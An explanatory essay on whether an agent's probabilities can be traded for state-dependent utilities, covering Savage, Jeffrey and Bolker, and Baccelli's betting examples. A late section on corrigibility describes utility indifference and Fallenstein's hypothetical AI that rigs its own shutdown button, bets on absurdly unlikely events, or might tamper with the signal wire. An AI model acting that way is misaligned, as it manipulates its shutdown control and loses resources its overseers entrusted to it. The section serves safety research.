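If a correctly reweighted agent never chooses worse than the original, its designer might as well pick whichever version is easier to work with, which is sometimes the one that mixes utilities into the probabilities. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out that professional traders often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they are, because it simplifies the mathematics. If a crash has a 10 per cent chance and a dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a crash, a trader can set the chance at about 18 per cent and treat all dollars alike.

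For most purposes, though, an agent with limited time and computing power seems better off with probabilities that contain no values, most obviously because it can check them. Suppose the original walker's prior fits the local records, in which 40 per cent of mornings are clear. The reweighted walker expects 32.5 per cent. If his factors apply afresh to each new day's weather, he will keep expecting 32.5 per cent for tomorrow however many records he reads, like the agent that favours heads results. His decisions about the umbrella don't suffer, but he can't tell from the records whether his probabilities are accurate unless he first removes the factors. One commenter on the same post argued more generally that, although many combinations of probability and utility give the right policy, nobody knows a better way to reach one than to get each part right separately.

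An outside observer may be able to use frequencies too. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) shows that an observer can identify both an agent's beliefs and its state-dependent utilities from how often it picks each option under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. The method assumes that signals affect beliefs "but not tastes" (*Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, UC Irvine's 2016 announcement of a talk by Lu). This doesn't conflict with the proof, which concerns what the agent does after each signal, not how often each signal arrives. The two walkers disagree about those frequencies.

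Separate probabilities are also easier to reuse when goals change. The original walker can apply his 30 per cent chance of rain to hanging out the washing or planning a picnic. The reweighted walker can reuse his 46 per cent too, but he must first double the dry-day value of every new goal. An agent that had learned only the products of probability and utility would be worse off still, because it couldn't recover the probabilities without knowing the old utilities and might have to start learning again.

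Computer scientists have studied this kind of reuse in machine learning, where the usual practice is to train a separate model for each loss function. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposes training a single predictor and choosing the loss function later, without going back to the data. The true probabilities would allow this for any loss, since each loss has a fixed rule that turns a probability into the best action. An omnipredictor is a learned substitute for the true probabilities. For every loss in some large class, there must be a rule that turns its predictions into actions almost as good as those of the best model in a comparison class. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the practical benefit as being able to choose a loss that suits the situation without retraining.

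How well predictions match observed frequencies affects whether they can be reused for different purposes. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) credits Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with showing that adjusting such a predictor's predictions afterwards cannot improve them under any proper loss, meaning a loss that rewards reporting the true probability. The paper also shows that this guarantee fails for smooth calibration, a weaker standard that is easier to test.

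Wei Dai, who wrote *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, tentatively offered two suggestions in the comments, one of which concerns how much updating an agent must do. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, had pointed out that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function. (If all the utilities are positive, multiplying them by the probabilities and rescaling the products to add to one gives the second probability function.) An agent with two probability functions would have to update both whenever it learned something, which is twice the updating it would need with one probability function and one utility function.

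Dai also suggested that a shared prior makes communication easier. Someone who has studied a question can pass on her conclusion to a person who shares her prior and trusts her. Otherwise she may have to give him all her evidence and let him reach his own conclusion. The original walker can tell a friend with the same prior that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and the friend can use that figure directly. To use it, the reweighted walker would have to know the factors and convert it to 46 per cent. Dai thought evolution should therefore have favoured humans who shared a prior, as far as possible, and differed in their utility functions instead.

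That is a guess about evolution, and several commenters doubted that people separate beliefs from values so neatly. One described a dog that is poked with a hot poker whenever it barks, and soon barks less. The dog may have learned that barking leads to pain, or it may just like barking less, and there may be no difference between the two in its nervous system. Another commenter thought the separation is useful only for creatures that do enough with their beliefs. Beliefs without values mixed in can serve as building blocks for inference, planning and reasoning about what might have been. For a sea slug or a robot vacuum cleaner, though, "the extra complexity isn't worth it".

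## Does the exchange survive if utility may depend only on outcomes?

The walker with the reweighted prior values an encumbered walk at 5 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Savage's theory forbids this, because it gives each outcome the same utility in every world where it occurs. The uniqueness of his probability function depends on that restriction, which seems to prevent moving the prior into the utilities.

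### How Savage gets a single prior

Savage starts from bets like the one on the brown and white eggs. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) presents a version in which an agent considers event E at least as probable as event F if it likes a bet that wins a prize when E happens at least as much as a bet that wins the same prize when F happens. For these comparisons to form a consistent order, the agent's preferences must satisfy several postulates. One is that at least two outcomes differ in value, since otherwise nothing could serve as a prize.

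Savage's third and fourth postulates matter most here. The third requires that an agent who prefers one outcome to another overall also prefers it given any event that matters to its choices. The fourth requires that an agent's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. A walker who would rather win $10 if it rains than if it stays dry must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is $1,000.

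So far this only ranks events by how likely the walker thinks they are. To get numerical probabilities, Savage assumes that one can divide the set of worlds as finely as one likes, which requires infinitely many worlds. Suppose the walker can also bet on a raffle with 1,000 tickets, which he thinks are all equally likely to win. If he is indifferent between getting a prize if it rains and getting the same prize if any of 600 named tickets is drawn, his probability of rain is 0.6. Gaifman and Liu point out that this part of the proof needs only two outcomes of different value.

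It's easy to see why the exchange formula fails under these conditions. Suppose outcomes x and y are both available in every world, and that x is better. After reweighting by the factors c(w), the difference in utility between them in world w is

[u(x) − u(y)] / c(w).

If utility depends only on the outcome, this difference must be the same in every world, and so must c(w). But multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor and then rescaling them to add to one leaves the prior unchanged.

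### Counting outcomes and worlds

That argument works only if the same two outcomes are possible in two different worlds, and the walker's problem has no such pair. He can be wet or encumbered in the rain, and encumbered or unencumbered in the dry, so only the encumbered walk is possible in both.

His prior can therefore still change. For example, his probability of rain can rise from 0.6 to 0.75 if getting wet is worth 0, an encumbered walk 5, and a dry, unencumbered walk 15. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.25 × 15 = 3.75. The gap is 1.25, which is the original gap of 1 divided by the normalising factor of 0.8. We get these utilities by subtracting 5 from both dry-weather entries in the reweighted table, which makes an encumbered walk worth 5 whatever the weather.

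The comment under *Utility vs Probability* about when beliefs and utilities can replace each other gives a general way to analyse such cases. For an agent with two acts, it defines a matrix M with a row for each world and a column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome in that world under the first act minus its probability under the second. The stake in a world is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the utility of its outcome. The vector p∗Mu lists each world's prior probability times its stake, and these products determine what the agent does.

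If the walker's first act is taking the umbrella and his second is leaving it, the matrix is as follows.

| | Wet | Encumbered | Dry, unencumbered | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −1 | 1 | 0 | u(encumbered) − u(wet) |
| No rain | 0 | 1 | −1 | u(encumbered) − u(unencumbered) |

Changing the utility of getting wet changes only the first stake, and changing the utility of an unencumbered walk changes only the second. Suitable utilities can therefore make up for any new prior that gives both kinds of weather a positive probability.

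Now suppose the walker has to bet on either rain or a dry day, and the only outcomes are winning and losing.

| | Win | Lose | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | −1 | u(win) − u(lose) |
| No rain | −1 | 1 | −[u(win) − u(lose)] |

Doubling the value of winning relative to losing doubles the stakes on both rain and a dry day, so it can't make up for a change in the odds. A walker whose prior for rain is 60 per cent bets on rain unless he sees evidence that favours a dry day by more than 3 to 2. If another walker's prior is 75 per cent, he needs evidence of more than 3 to 1 before he bets on a dry day. No utilities for winning and losing can make either walker behave like the other, so a walker's bets fix his prior odds.

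According to the comment, any new prior that doesn't rule out further worlds can be exchanged for new utilities if M is right-invertible, meaning that one can produce any list of stakes by choosing the right utilities. The comment's author expects this to hold in most practical cases because "there will be more possible worlds than outcomes". But the condition requires the reverse. Under either act the probabilities of the outcomes add to one, so the differences in each row of M add to zero. The rank of M, which is the number of stakes one can set independently, is therefore at most the number of outcomes minus one. With n worlds, one needs at least n + 1 outcomes. (Worlds where the two acts are equally good don't count, since they have no effect on the choice.)

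Counting free parameters gives the same answer. A prior over n worlds has n − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities must add to one. A utility function over m outcomes has m − 2, because its zero and unit are arbitrary. The utilities can match every change of prior only if m − 2 is at least n − 1. With two worlds, that requires at least three outcomes, and the umbrella problem has three.

Some changes of prior can be exchanged for changes of utility even when there are more worlds than outcomes. Adding the morning sky to the walker's example gives four worlds but still three outcomes. The stake depends on the weather and not on the sky, so new utilities can have the same effect as a change in the odds of rain. They can't have the same effect as a prior on which rainy days are more likely to begin with a clear sky, because that would require different stakes in two worlds that have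 the same row in M. The comment suggests treating worlds as computer programs that take an act as input and return an outcome, possibly at random. There are infinitely many such programs, so if the list of outcomes is finite, most changes of prior over the programs have no matching change of utility.

Labelling each outcome with the world where it occurs restores the freedom. The bet on the weather then has four outcomes: winning in the rain, losing in the rain, winning in the dry and losing in the dry. Each row of M has its own columns, so the two stakes are independent again. The same labelling works for any number of worlds, as long as the two acts have different results in each. Formally, utility still depends only on outcomes, so whether the prior is fixed depends on whether winning in the rain and winning in the dry count as one outcome or two.

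### The same bets in dollars and yen

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued in 1990 that Savage's probability is unique only relative to the choice of which outcomes are assumed to have constant value. Baccelli illustrates their argument with payments in two currencies.

Suppose a trader doesn't know whether a dollar will buy 100 yen (world A) or 200 yen (world B). She is indifferent between receiving $100 if A is actual and receiving $100 if B is actual. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both worlds concludes that she considers them equally likely.

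But $100 is 10,000 yen in world A and 20,000 yen in world B, so the trader is also indifferent between 10,000 yen in A and 20,000 yen in B. Suppose a second observer assumes that a yen has a constant value and that the trader's utility is proportional to the amount she receives. This observer reasons that

P(A) × 10,000 = P(B) × 20,000,

and concludes that she considers A twice as likely as B. Both observers have seen the same choices, and both can apply Savage's theorem to them. Her preferences satisfy his postulates when the outcomes are amounts of dollars, and also when they are amounts of yen. Each time the theorem yields a unique probability for world A, but it is 1/2 in dollars and 2/3 in yen.

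The postulates do prevent an observer from treating both currencies as constant at once. The trader doesn't mind which world carries a $100 prize, but she would rather have a prize of 10,000 yen in A than in B. If both prizes counted as constant outcomes, she would break the fourth postulate. So at most one of the currencies has a constant value for her, but her preferences don't show which one, if either.

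(How far the odds move depends on how the trader values money. If her utility is the logarithm of the amount, converting dollars to yen only adds a different constant in each world, and she has even odds in both currencies. If it is the square root, the odds in yen are about 1.4 to 1.)

Asking what she would spend the money on doesn't settle the matter. If she buys her food in dollars at the same prices in both worlds, the first observer's assumption looks more plausible. But then we need to know whether food is worth the same to her in A as in B, and bets paid in food can't answer that either. In a later paper, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane called the assumption of constant value "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts" (quoted in Baccelli, 2021, *Expected Utility in 3D*).

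Frank Ramsey's older method, which starts from an event of probability one half, has the same gap. On one reading, an event qualifies if the agent is indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and the reverse. World A passes this test when the prizes are in dollars and fails it when they are in yen. Passing shows only that the event and its opposite have the same product of probability and weight. Ramsey himself required the event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't care whether it happens. According to Baccelli, this requirement is meant to ensure that the prizes are worth the same either way, which assumes what the method would have to show.

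### A bet on a wife's recovery

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) describes a more troubling case than the currency example, where one might hope that a sensible observer would pick the right unit. A man's gravely ill wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops the case in detail. The man, Mr Smith, might be a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife has good reason to want his opinion before she agrees to the operation. A decision theorist offers him monetary bets on whether she survives. If she survives, $x is worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways he might value money if she dies.

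| If she dies, he is | $x is then worth | He gives her survival | His bets suggest | Savage's postulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √x | 1/2 | no consistent answer | the fourth fails |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event | the third fails |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | she is certain to survive | all hold |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | she has a 2/3 chance of surviving | all hold |

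Suppose the cautious husband can bet either on his wife's death, to which he gives a 50 per cent chance, or on an event that has a 10 per cent chance and can happen only if she survives. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him, and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of $9, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, and the other is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His choices make him seem to think the 10 per cent event is more likely than her death when the prize is large, and less likely when it is small. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but his choice changes because his attitude to risk depends on whether she lives.

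The ascetic husband would rather not have money if his wife dies, so a bet on her death is worth less to him than a bet on something impossible, which never pays. The theorist would at least notice a problem with both husbands, since no probability function fits their bets. That doesn't show that either man is irrational. Baccelli regards the fourth postulate as a condition for measuring beliefs by bets, not as a requirement of rationality.

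The other two husbands' bets don't show the theorist that anything is wrong. If nothing would matter to Mr Smith after his wife's death, he has no reason to bet on it. He bets like a man who is certain that she will live, so Savage's method attributes that certainty to him. The downhearted husband thinks his wife's chances are even and will bet on her death, but $100 is worth 50 units of utility to him if she lives and only 25 if she dies. The method therefore infers odds of 2 to 1 in favour of survival, and his wife would be told that an expert gives her a two-thirds chance.

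These last two cases seem to me the strongest evidence against reading Savage's probabilities as beliefs, because there is nothing odd about either man. 

Grief often makes money matter less, and the postulates can't tell a grieving man from a confident one.

*Expected Utility in 3D* describes how much freedom remains in general. The third and fourth postulates rule out some variation in utility between worlds, such as the changes of direction and risk attitude in the first two husbands. They still allow the factors that flattened the walker's prior, so, as Baccelli notes, one could attribute the same uniform prior to every agent who satisfies the postulates, even though the agents behave differently. He works with finitely many worlds, where close variants of Savage's theorem apply. Strengthening the postulates wouldn't help, because the rival descriptions fit the same preferences.

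The devastated husband cares about money if his wife lives, so his bets show only that he gives her some chance of survival. They are consistent with any probability of her death below one.

Baccelli points out that the agent's choices reveal more about its desires than about its beliefs. In every world that affects those choices, the rival descriptions give the agent the same ranking of outcomes, the same ranking of the differences between them, and the same aversion to risk. The theorist would be right that the downhearted husband is neutral towards risk whether or not his wife lives, and wrong about how likely he thinks she is to live. But his desires also include how much more $100 matters to him if she lives, and his bets leave that as uncertain as his belief.

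### Outcomes in the wrong world

A defender of Savage could reply that the theorist has described Mr Smith's outcomes badly. Having $100 and a living wife is a different outcome from having $100 and a dead wife, so there is no reason to expect him to value them equally.

Gaifman and Liu discuss a milder example from Savage's book, where he took this position. A woman going on a picnic can buy a tennis racket or a bathing suit, but doesn't know whether the picnic will be near a tennis court or near water. Owning the racket is better near a court and owning the bathing suit is better near water, so neither possession has a constant value. Savage answered that outcomes, rather than being possessions, should be experiences, such as "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim.

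Describing outcomes this fully makes it more plausible that each has the same value wherever it occurs. But many of them can then occur in only one kind of world. Savage's proof tacitly assumes that every outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every world. In the picnic example, there would have to be an act that gives the woman a refreshing swim with her friends even when there is no water nearby. Mr Smith would need to have preferences about an act that leaves him with $100 and a living wife in the worlds where she has died.

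Even Savage's standard illustration of his theory has this problem. A man has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If it is good and he adds it, he gets a six-egg omelette. The constant act for that outcome would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten, which Gaifman and Liu call miraculous. Peter Fishburn noticed that the proof depends on constant acts, and in 1970 he observed that two worlds might have no possible outcomes in common. This is true of the fully labelled outcomes above, where one can change the prior freely unless one allows the impossible acts.

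One could avoid miracles by replacing each outcome with a sum of money that the agent considers equally good. Gaifman and Liu reject this because it gives up the main attraction of Savage's theory, its ability to evaluate things other than money and goods. Using money would also bring back the trader's problem of which currency to use.

Their own solution is to require constant acts for only two outcomes, one better than the other. Bets between these two are enough to derive the probabilities. One can then measure the utility of any act that falls between them in value by finding a bet the agent considers equally good. If the man is indifferent between adding the sixth egg to the bowl and a bet with a 70 per cent chance of the better outcome, adding the egg has a utility of 0.7. This method doesn't require him to imagine a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. Gaifman and Liu show that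 it works for any problem with finitely many events, acts and outcomes.

This removes nearly all the impossible acts, but the probabilities now depend entirely on the two outcomes that remain. Two outcomes count as constant as long as the agent's preference between them stays the same whatever event she supposes has happened. The trader prefers $100 to nothing in both worlds, and 10,000 yen to nothing in both, so either pair qualifies. Her probability for world A is 1/2 if we start from the dollar pair and 2/3 if we start from the yen pair.

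## What if the agent's actions affect which world is actual?

The exchange formula relies on the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect which world is actual. The walker's umbrella doesn't change the weather, and the trader's bets don't change the exchange rate. But people often act to make one kind of world more likely than another. A patient takes medicine to improve the chance of recovery, and a gardener feeds her roses to make them more likely to bloom.

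### A normalising factor for each act

Suppose the gardener assigns a utility of 2 to a summer in which her roses bloom and 1 to any other summer. The roses have a 50 per cent chance of blooming if she leaves them alone and a 60 per cent chance if she feeds them, and feeding them doesn't itself lower her utility. Leaving them alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and feeding them has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so she feeds them.

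Write P(w|a) for the probability of world w if the agent takes act a. The reweighted probabilities must add to one under each act, so each act needs its own normalising factor:

P′(w|a) = c(w)P(w|a) / Z(a), where Z(a) = Σ c(w)P(w|a).

If we divide the utilities by c(w) as before, the factors still cancel in each world, and the new expected utility is

EU′(a) = EU(a) / Z(a).

Dividing every score by the same Z did not change the ranking, but dividing each score by a different number can. Suppose the factor is 4 in worlds where the roses bloom and 1 in the others.

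| | Leave them alone | Feed them |
|---|---|---|
| Original chance of blooming | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Original expected utility | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Z(a) | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| New chance of blooming | 0.8 | 0.857 |
| New expected utility | 0.600 | 0.571 |

The gardener now leaves her roses alone. Dividing by 4 has lowered the utility of a summer with roses from 2 to 0.5, while a summer without them is still worth 1, so she would rather they failed. The walker's new utilities could make rain better or worse overall without affecting what he did, because he couldn't choose the weather. The gardener can partly choose whether her roses bloom, so it matters to her how good each world is, as well as how much her acts change things within it. (Economists have tried to turn this to advantage, by using agents' influence over states to measure their beliefs.)

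One could prevent the reversal by also multiplying the utilities under each act by that act's Z(a). But a summer with roses would then be worth 1.25 if she had left them alone and 1.4 if she had fed them, only because she thinks feeding works. Her utility function would contain a belief about fertiliser, so she would have to revise her utilities whenever she learned more about fertiliser.

A better repair is to include in each world's description what would happen under every act. The simplest list of worlds that fits the gardener's numbers has three.

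| | Probability | Utility if left alone | Utility if fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roses bloom either way | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| They bloom only if fed | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| They fail either way | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing she does affects which of these worlds is actual, so the original proof applies. Her choice matters only in the second world, where feeding is better, so she feeds the roses no matter which positive factors we choose. But these factors apply to how the roses would respond to food. They can't reproduce a factor of 4 on blooming itself, because in the second world the roses bloom under one act and not the other.

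The exchange is therefore safe when the factors depend only on unriggable events, meaning events whose probability the agent cannot change. For example, if the gardener's factors depend on whether it rains in June, Z(a) is the same for both of her acts.

### Where to put the zero

The reversal also depends on where the zero of the utility scale is, which shouldn't matter. If we subtract 1 from both of the gardener's utilities, a summer with roses is worth 1 and a summer without them is worth 0, and her preferences don't change. But with the same factors, leaving the roses alone now scores 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and feeding them scores 0.6/2.8 = 0.214, so she feeds them, as she did originally.

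If we subtract 2/3 instead, the utilities are 4/3 and 1/3. Dividing the first by 4 makes them equal, so the reweighted gardener doesn't care whether the roses bloom. If we subtract less than 2/3, she wants them to fail, and if we subtract more, she wants them to bloom.

This is why Armstrong warns, in *Utility vs Probability*, about the choice of zero when an AI can affect the event X. Moving the zero before doubling adds a constant only in the worlds where X happens, which changes how much the AI wants X to happen. To fix this, he chooses the constant so that the AI's expected utility is the same whether or not X happens, as with the gardener and the 2/3. The AI then has no reason to cause or prevent X.

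The remedy has two drawbacks. First, the designer needs access to the AI's probabilities to choose the constant, because the expected utility of X depends on how likely the AI thinks the various X-worlds are. Doubling utilities doesn't require knowing what the AI believes. Second, the balance can fail once the AI learns something. In Armstrong's example, someone the AI dislikes is going to bet on a coin toss. If that person is equally likely to back either side, the AI may be indifferent between heads and tails beforehand, but once the person has bet on heads, the AI prefers tails. To keep it indifferent, the designer has to add a suitable constant for every event that could happen before the toss. Armstrong says this is why his method, utility indifference, is so complicated.

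### The infinite improbability drive

Benja Fallenstein found a more dramatic failure in a version of utility indifference from a paper on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI. The AI starts with an ordinary utility function u and takes a first action. People may then press a shutdown button, after which the AI should follow a second utility function that rewards shutting down safely. To stop the AI from caring whether anyone presses the button, the designers add a correction to its utility after a press, so that its expected utility then equals the expected value of u if nobody presses.

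Let p be the probability of a press given the first action a. The AI's expected utility is then

(1 − p) × E[u | no press, a] + p × E[u | no press, a] = E[u | no press, a].

Because p cancels, the AI chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. In the exchange, the factor is 1 in worlds without a press and 0 in worlds with one, and Z(a) is 1 − p. The AI's score is divided by Z(a), which the AI can change by changing p.

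Suppose a lottery ticket costs the AI 1 unit of utility and has a one in 10 million chance of winning a million. An ordinary agent would value it at 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and not buy it. But this AI can buy the ticket and build a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. If nothing presses the button, the ticket has won, so the plan scores 999,999. Fallenstein, borrowing a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, described the AI as acting as if it had an "infinite improbability drive" that could make arbitrarily unlikely events happen. In fact the ticket will almost certainly lose and the device will shut the AI down.

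In Armstrong's original proposal, by contrast, the shutdown signal travels along a wire that occasionally fails, and the AI can't influence whether it does. The correction applies only when someone presses the button and the signal gets through. It makes the AI's expected utility the same as when someone presses the button and the signal fails, so the AI acts as if any signal were bound to fail.

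Fallenstein couldn't find an improbability drive in this version, but wasn't sure whether one could prove that none exists. The normalising factor suggests why the lottery trick no longer works. If the wire fails 1 per cent of the time, the factor is 1 when nobody presses the button, 0 when someone does and the signal gets through, and 100 when someone does and the signal fails. Then

Z(a) = (1 − p) + p × 0.99 × 0 + p × 0.01 × 100 = 1,

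whatever p is. The AI gains nothing by arranging for the button to be pressed. If it could tamper with the wire, though, it could make sure that someone pressed the button and that the signal failed only if its ticket won, and the drive would be back.

Even if the AI can't touch the wire, it makes the same choices as an agent with a false belief about the wire, and people can take its money. In Fallenstein's example, the signal has only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of failing. The AI makes sure someone will press the button, then bets everything it owns that the signal will fail, against a stake ten times as large. It loses the bet. This is a mistake for the people who wanted the AI to look after the money, but not by the AI's modified utility function, because the correction cancels any loss in worlds where the signal gets through.

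### Ranking propositions instead of acts

In *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility theory that doesn't require worlds to be independent of acts. As the contents of *The Logic of Decision* indicate, he treats acts as propositions. "I feed the roses" is a proposition like "the roses bloom", and the agent has a probability and a utility for both. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that one can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Its utility is the expected utility given that it is true:

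U(A) = Σ P(w)U(w) / P(A), with the sum over the worlds in A.

The utility of each world now covers everything that happens there, including what the agent does, so we can write U(w) instead of U(w,a).

Broome illustrates the theory with Savage's "refreshing swim with friends". A swimmer may get cramp and may then drown, so the value of the swim depends on the probabilities of both. Suppose someone gives a swim with cramp a probability of 0.02 and a utility of −30, and a swim without cramp a probability of 0.18 and a utility of 10. The utility of going for a swim is then (0.02 × −30 + 0.18 × 10) / 0.20 = 6. The value of a swim with cramp is itself an average over what might happen next. In the mathematician Ethan Bolker's axioms for Jeffrey's theory, one can always divide a proposition further in this way, so no proposition is a final outcome.

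The theory can represent an agent's influence on the world if each outcome is divided according to whether the agent takes the act. Conditioning on the act then removes the worlds where the agent doesn't take it and rescales the rest, without changing their relative probabilities. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote about a theory of the same form, proposed this division in reply to a reader who objected that the theory couldn't represent an act that changes the chances of two equally likely outcomes to 20 and 80 per cent.

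| | Agent takes the act | Agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second outcome | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each outcome has a total probability of 0.5. The worlds in the first column also have a total probability of 0.5. If we keep only those worlds and divide each one's probability by that total, the chances become 20 and 80 per cent.

But conditional probability doesn't distinguish between an act that causes something and an act that is merely evidence of it. Suppose the walker's knee aches slightly before rain, and the ache makes him more likely to take his umbrella without his noticing why. The chance of rain given that he leaves the umbrella at home might then be 30 per cent instead of 60. With his original utilities, Jeffrey's formula gives leaving it a score of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 against 5 for taking it, although leaving it at home doesn't prevent rain. Causal decision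 theorists object to Jeffrey's theory for this reason. Broome thinks the objection may be right if the theory is about decision, but doesn't affect it as a theory of how good prospects are. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem like Bolker's for causal decision theory, using the probability of a world under the supposition that the agent performs a given act.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent can have probabilities for its own acts. Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation, and James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Decision Theory*). These probabilities don't directly affect which act Jeffrey's formula recommends, because the probability of an act cancels when we condition on it.

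Jeffrey's theory has these difficulties, but it avoids the miraculous acts that Savage needed. Jeffrey combines propositions only by "or", and each proposition keeps the probability that the agent actually gives it. The agent can therefore leave out any act she thinks is physically absurd. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay, gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

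### Finding probabilities without bets

Bolker's axioms include two distinctive conditions on preferences among propositions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that "A or B" rank between A and B when the two can't both be true. Impartiality makes it possible to compare probabilities without gambles.

*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) gives an example. Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, where either Alice or Bob will handle it. Suppose that rejection by Alice is exactly as bad for her as rejection by Bob, and that she would rather learn "accepted, or rejected by Alice" than "accepted, or rejected by Bob". Since acceptance is equally good and rejection equally bad in both messages, she must consider rejection less likely given the first message than given the second. This means she thinks Bob is more likely than Alice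 to reject her paper.

For example, suppose acceptance has probability 0.2 and utility 1, rejection by Alice has probability 0.1, rejection by Bob has probability 0.3, and both rejections have utility 0. The message that either acceptance or Alice's rejection occurred is worth 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and the message that either acceptance or Bob's rejection occurred is worth 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Impartiality requires that if two equally good propositions pass this test for equal probability with a third proposition that is better or worse than they are, they pass it with every such proposition.

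The test works only for propositions that are equally good. Acceptance and rejection are not equally good, so some changes to their probabilities can be offset by changes to their utilities without altering the agent's preferences.

### One free parameter

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gives a theorem on when probabilities and utilities exist for Jeffrey's model, and another on how far the agent's preferences determine them. According to Samet and Schmeidler, Kurt Gödel had suggested the structure of the remaining freedom to Jeffrey. If P and U fit an agent's preferences, so do

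P′(A) = P(A)[γU(A) + δ] and U′(A) = [αU(A) + β] / [γU(A) + δ],

where α, β, γ and δ are fixed numbers that meet three conditions. The factor γU + δ must be positive everywhere so that no probability is negative. It must average one under the old prior so that the new probabilities add to one. And αδ − βγ must be positive so that the ranking stays the same. The reason for the last condition is that, if two propositions have old utilities x and y, the difference between their new utilities is

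(αδ − βγ)(x − y) / [(γx + δ)(γy + δ)].

The denominator is positive, so the new difference has the same sign as x − y exactly when αδ − βγ is positive.

This is a form of reweighting in which the factor c(w) must now be γU(w) + δ, a straight-line function of the world's utility, so two equally good worlds must have the same factor. If α is 1 and β is 0, the new utility is the old one divided by the factor, as in the original exchange. The normalising factor Z(a) still differs between acts, but it is now γEU(a) + δ. EU(a) divided by Z(a) rises whenever EU(a) rises, so the acts keep their order.

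The gardener's reversal violates the third condition. Her factors of 4 and 1 for utilities of 2 and 1 lie on the line 3U − 2, so γ is 3 and δ is −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, αδ − βγ is −2, and the ranking turns upside down. Subtracting 1 from the utilities first makes β = −1 and αδ − βγ = 1, and the ranking survives. Subtracting 2/3 makes it zero, which is the case where she doesn't mind what happens. β therefore does the work of Armstrong's constant. (Rescaling the factors so that they average one doesn't change any of these signs.)

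The requirement that the factors lie on a straight line only matters when there are at least three levels of utility, because any two factors lie on one. Suppose a bad, a middling and a good world have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and each has a probability of 1/3. Let α = 1, β = 0 and γ = δ = ½. The factors are then ½, 1 and 1½, which average 1, and αδ − βγ is ½. The new probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the new utilities are 0, 1 and 4/3.

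| Proposition | Old utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad or middling | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Middling | 1 | 1 |
| Bad or good | 1 | 1 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 1 |
| Middling or good | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Good | 2 | 1.33 |

The order is the same in both columns, including the three-way tie. Samet and Schmeidler use this example, with the new utilities on a different scale, and describe the second agent as more optimistic but more content. It thinks the good world is three times as likely as the bad one, but it gains only a third as much utility in going from the middling world to the good one as in going from the bad one to the middling one. The first agent thinks the good and bad worlds are equally likely and values both steps equally. Samet and Schmeidler prove that greater optimism always goes with greater contentment in this sense, and that all the priors that fit an agent's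 preferences can be ordered from least to most optimistic.

For these three worlds the line is short. The factors have to be 1 − γ, 1 and 1 + γ, with γ between −1 and 1. The middling world always keeps its probability of 1/3, while the good world's can be anything between 0 and 2/3. The original exchange allowed any prior that gave all three a positive probability. Jeffrey's theory allows one free parameter however many worlds there are, so one usually can't flatten a simplicity prior or replace it with another of one's choice. (This assumes that one can divide each world further, for instance by where a spinner stops. With three indivisible worlds there would be only seven propositions to rank, and more pairs of functions would fit.)

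There is less freedom in Jeffrey's theory because the agent also has preferences about things it can't bring about. We could add 100 to both of the walker's utilities for rain because we looked only at his choice between two acts. In Jeffrey's theory, the same change would make him hope for rain, so he would rank "it rains" above "it stays dry".

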